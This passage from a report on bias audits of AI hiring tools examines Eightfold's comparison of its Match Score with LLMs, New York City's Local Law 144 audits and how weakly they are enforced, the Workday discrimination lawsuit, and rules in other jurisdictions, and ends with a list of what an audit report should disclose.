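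Fear of lawsuits discourages employers from testing their tools and from publishing the results. An applicant who sues could use a memo stating that the tool disadvantages older applicants as evidence that the employer knew. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) suggests that employers consider having outside lawyers review their audits under legal privilege. Privilege can keep advice and discussions with lawyers out of court, but it generally does not protect the underlying facts, such as how many people the tool rejected. Applicants never see a privileged audit, so the employer cannot use it to reassure them.

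### A vendor's study of its own model

The comparison by Anzenberg and colleagues shows how much a reader can learn from a company's published study of its own model. All four researchers work for Eightfold, and the table compares the company's hiring model, Match Score, with nine LLMs. Accuracy here is the probability that a model scores a successful applicant above an unsuccessful one.

| | Match Score | Best result among the LLMs |
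|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (AUROC) | 0.85 | 0.77 (GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5) |
| Lowest impact ratio by sex | 0.933 | 0.997 (GPT-4o) |
| Lowest impact ratio by race | 0.957 | 0.809 (DeepSeek R1) |
| Lowest impact ratio by race and sex combined | 0.906 | 0.773 (GPT-4o) |

An outsider can check the arithmetic, because the paper gives selection rates by group for three of the models. For Match Score, dividing the lowest rate by race (64.3%) by the highest (67.2%) does give 0.957. A careful reader can also find overstated claims. The paper rules out noise as an explanation for the LLMs' disparities, but GPT-4o's ratio by race fell below 0.8 only for Native Americans, at 0.774 ± 0.071, so the true figure could be above 0.8.

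The paper also prints an example of the prompt, so anyone can try it on other CVs. The prompt ends with an instruction in capital letters not to judge candidates by race, gender, disability and other protected traits. The LLMs showed racial disparities even with this instruction and with the names removed. As in several earlier studies, the researchers did not test the prompt without the instruction, so its effect is unknown.

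Outsiders can't rerun Match Score, which is proprietary, or check how Eightfold drew its sample. They also can't tell whether the accuracy comparison was fair. The comparison counted applicants as successful if they reached a stage such as an on-site interview or an offer, but the paper doesn't say whether recruiters saw Match Score's rating when deciding whom to advance. If they did, the rating would partly have produced the outcomes it seemed to predict.

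The published figures also point to missing data. Match Score selected 59.9% of men overall, but between 62.4% and 65.1% of the men in each racial group. The most likely explanation is that men who did not state their race were selected less often. The paper doesn't report how many such men there were.

None of this shows that Match Score is biased. The study is reasonable evidence that a model trained for hiring can have smaller disparities than an LLM with a single prompt, but someone outside Eightfold would have to repeat it before another employer relied on the exact figures.

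### What New York City requires

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), an early study of the law. The city's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year.

The New York City Administrative Code defines a bias audit as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor, so an internal audit does not satisfy the law. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) excludes from the auditor's role anyone who was involved in using, developing or distributing the tool. It also excludes anyone who works for the employer or vendor during the audit or has a financial interest in either. The employer or vendor may still hire the auditor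 and supply the data, so most of these audits are commissioned audits as this report uses the term.

If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates a selection rate and an impact ratio for each of 23 groups: two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. The employer must publish the results on its website, along with the number of people whose group is unknown.

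For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead calculates the share of each group that scored above the median of all applicants. This can miss a large disparity at the top. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and 50 from each score above the median. The ratio of the two shares is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, 15 from one group and 5 from the other, the ratio of the groups' interview rates is 0.33.

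The rules do not require a test of statistical significance either. In the city's example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids some of these unstable figures but can also hide disparities affecting the smallest groups.

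The law does not require much of what earlier sections recommend, such as paired tests, an examination of the prompt, or any figures on age or disability. It lets the auditor pool data from different jobs and employers, which can hide a disparity in one job. The city's guidance, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), forbids auditors from inferring applicants' groups, which Kaya and Bogers did from first names. It also exempts software that searches a CV database for people to contact, as Jobindex's tool does.

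The law also does not require an employer to change or abandon a tool with a poor audit result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The city takes its racial categories from the federal report on staff demographics. The EEOC has proposed ending that report, so the city may have to write its own definitions.

### What happened when audits became mandatory

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

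The other 253 may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same software, and only one would need an audit because it gave the software's score more weight than any other factor. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Nobody outside a company can check this, so the researchers call a missing audit "null compliance" when it could be either lawful or unlawful.

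The published results were mostly favourable, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had withdrawn a report with ratios below 0.8 before the search began. The researchers put the largest possible fine at $547,500 a year and note that a discrimination case can cost far more, so withholding a bad result could be cheaper. The evidence fits selective publication but can't show how common it is.

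Gerchick and colleagues collected more reports than the earlier study and covered a longer period. Their 44 reports, published between July 2023 and early November 2024, contained 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This may be broadly consistent with the earlier study, in which nine out of 386 ratios (2.3%) were below 0.8, because an audit can contain 23 ratios. If each had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about 41% of audits would include at least one such ratio.

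The reports often lacked basic information. Gerchick and colleagues could not find the tool's date of first use in 86% of audits or the jobs it covered in 62%. Some employers posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue with identical results, apparently from the same analysis, so readers could not tell how much of the data came from each employer.

The law allows test data when real data is insufficient, and 16% of the reports used test data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the audit did not test the tool at all.

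In 83% of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. To show how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated a range for each group's selection rate. Let s be the number of the group's members who advanced, n the number who applied, and x the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its rate would lie between two extremes:

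lowest rate = s ÷ (n + x)

highest rate = (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

Suppose 50 more people applied for the insurer's claims job without stating their group. If all 50 belonged to group Y, its rate would be between 90 ÷ 250 = 36% and 140 ÷ 250 = 56%, depending on how many of them were selected. Group X's rate is 60%, so the impact ratio would be between 0.60 and 0.93. By the same calculation, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that applicants whose group is unknown are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they were distributed like the known applicants, the 70% would fall to 28%.

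The insurer can narrow its range because it knows how many of the 50 applicants of unknown group advanced. If 26 advanced and 24 did not, group Y's lowest possible rate is 90 ÷ 224 and its highest is 116 ÷ 226. With group X's rate still at 60%, the ratio is between 0.67 and 0.86. This is why Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish results for applicants whose group is unknown.

The city did little to catch such problems. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the city's department had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same set. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that three-quarters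 of the staff's test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the right department, and that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

The city agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to create a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller found. Timko and Schmidt expect more consistent enforcement. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and carried out the audits in a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, so stricter enforcement would bring it business.

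### The lawsuit against Workday

A lawsuit can uncover data that no voluntary audit would reveal, but the case against Workday also shows how slow and incomplete this route is. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging that its screening software discriminated by race, age and disability. The court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, but accepted that it could plausibly be an agent of the employers, who may have delegated to it the task of advancing and rejecting candidates (summarised in Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). A vendor may therefore be liable even when the employer formally makes the decision.

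In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed people aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. In June 2026 she let claims under California law proceed, along with a claim that the software rejects people based on proxies for disability or illness, such as gaps in employment (Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026)). Workday called the claims false and said it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. Workday is describing an internal audit, which outsiders cannot judge without seeing the tests and their results. An audit under New York's law would not settle the age or disability claims either, because such an audit covers neither trait.

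On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the group suing it for age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of these people. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the company handed over does not include ages. If so, even a court order has not produced the figures needed to calculate selection rates by age. An auditor could estimate age from graduation dates, but only with access to the applications.

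Workday adds that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or no reply, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because most applicants for any job are rejected or get no reply. It would be more useful to compare how often each age group advanced with and without the features. The judge will hear both sides on March 9, 2027, and has not yet ruled on whether the software discriminates.

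### Rules elsewhere

The US government is withdrawing from this kind of case. Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, tells federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the EEOC had supported Mobley earlier in the case, citing guidance on AI and adverse impact that it later deleted. The law firm Fisher Phillips expects few or no new federal cases of this kind, and more from state agencies and private plaintiffs (*Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*).

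California's rules on automated hiring tools, in force since October 2025, make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination case, though they do not require an audit. Relevant evidence includes how recent and thorough the testing was and how the employer responded to the results. An employer that fears an audit would create evidence against it must therefore also consider that having no audit can count against it. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law in effect since October 1, 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

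The EU's AI Act classifies recruitment software as high-risk and requires the provider to examine its training data for possible biases. Providers of employment tools generally assess their own compliance, so the EU relies on internal audits, which New York does not accept.

| Rule | Main duty | Does it require an audit of data or outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yearly audit by an independent auditor, with published results | Outcomes, by sex and race only |
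| California's 2025 rules | No discrimination through automated tools; employers keep records for four years | Neither, but testing counts as evidence |
| Colorado's 2024 law, as passed | Yearly impact assessment covering the risk of discrimination | Neither as a fixed calculation; the assessment touches on both |
| US federal law (Title VII) | No discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin | Neither |
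| EU AI Act | Data governance, documentation and human oversight for high-risk tools | Data; it sets no impact ratio |

Colorado postponed its law from February to June 2026 while legislators reconsidered its content. The EU's duties for high-risk tools were due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. Employers should check the current text of both laws before planning around them.

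### What an audit report should disclose

A reader can judge an audit, whoever runs it, only if the report gives enough detail to repeat the calculations and notice what is missing. The table uses the insurer's figures as an example.

| Item | What the insurer would report | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool version | The model's exact name and version, its settings, its date of first use and the dates of the data | Check whether the results apply to the tool in use today |
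| Full prompt | The standing instructions, company description, job description and any fairness instruction | Repeat the test and look for wording that could affect the result |
| Jobs | Claims handlers and sales agents, each reported separately | See disparities that a merged figure would hide |
| Sample sizes | For claims handlers, 120 of 200 advanced from group X and 90 of 200 from group Y | Recalculate the impact ratio (0.75) and z (3.0) |
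| Missing data | 50 more applicants of unknown group, of whom 26 advanced | Work out that the ratio could be between 0.67 and 0.86 |
| Tests run | Every test, including those that found nothing; in the name test, the decision changed for 60 of 400 applications | Allow for chance findings and see which groups the insurer did not test |
| Corrections tried | Every instruction tested; with the one chosen, the gap was 2.0 points (margin 3.5), against 5.0 (margin 3.8) without it | See that the improvement could be due to chance |
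| Auditor | Who ran the audit, who paid, what they could access and who could change or withhold the report | Judge the incentives behind it |

The insurer may not want to publish its prompt, because applicants could tailor their CVs to it. It could instead let an outside reviewer read the prompt and rerun some of the tests. Gerchick and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for models, in which auditors run any test they like through a remote connection without seeing the weights.

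Old reports should also stay online. Gerchick and colleagues found that some employers or auditors replaced each audit with the next one at the same web address, erasing the earlier results. If the insurer did that after changing its prompt, nobody outside the company could compare the gap before and after the change.
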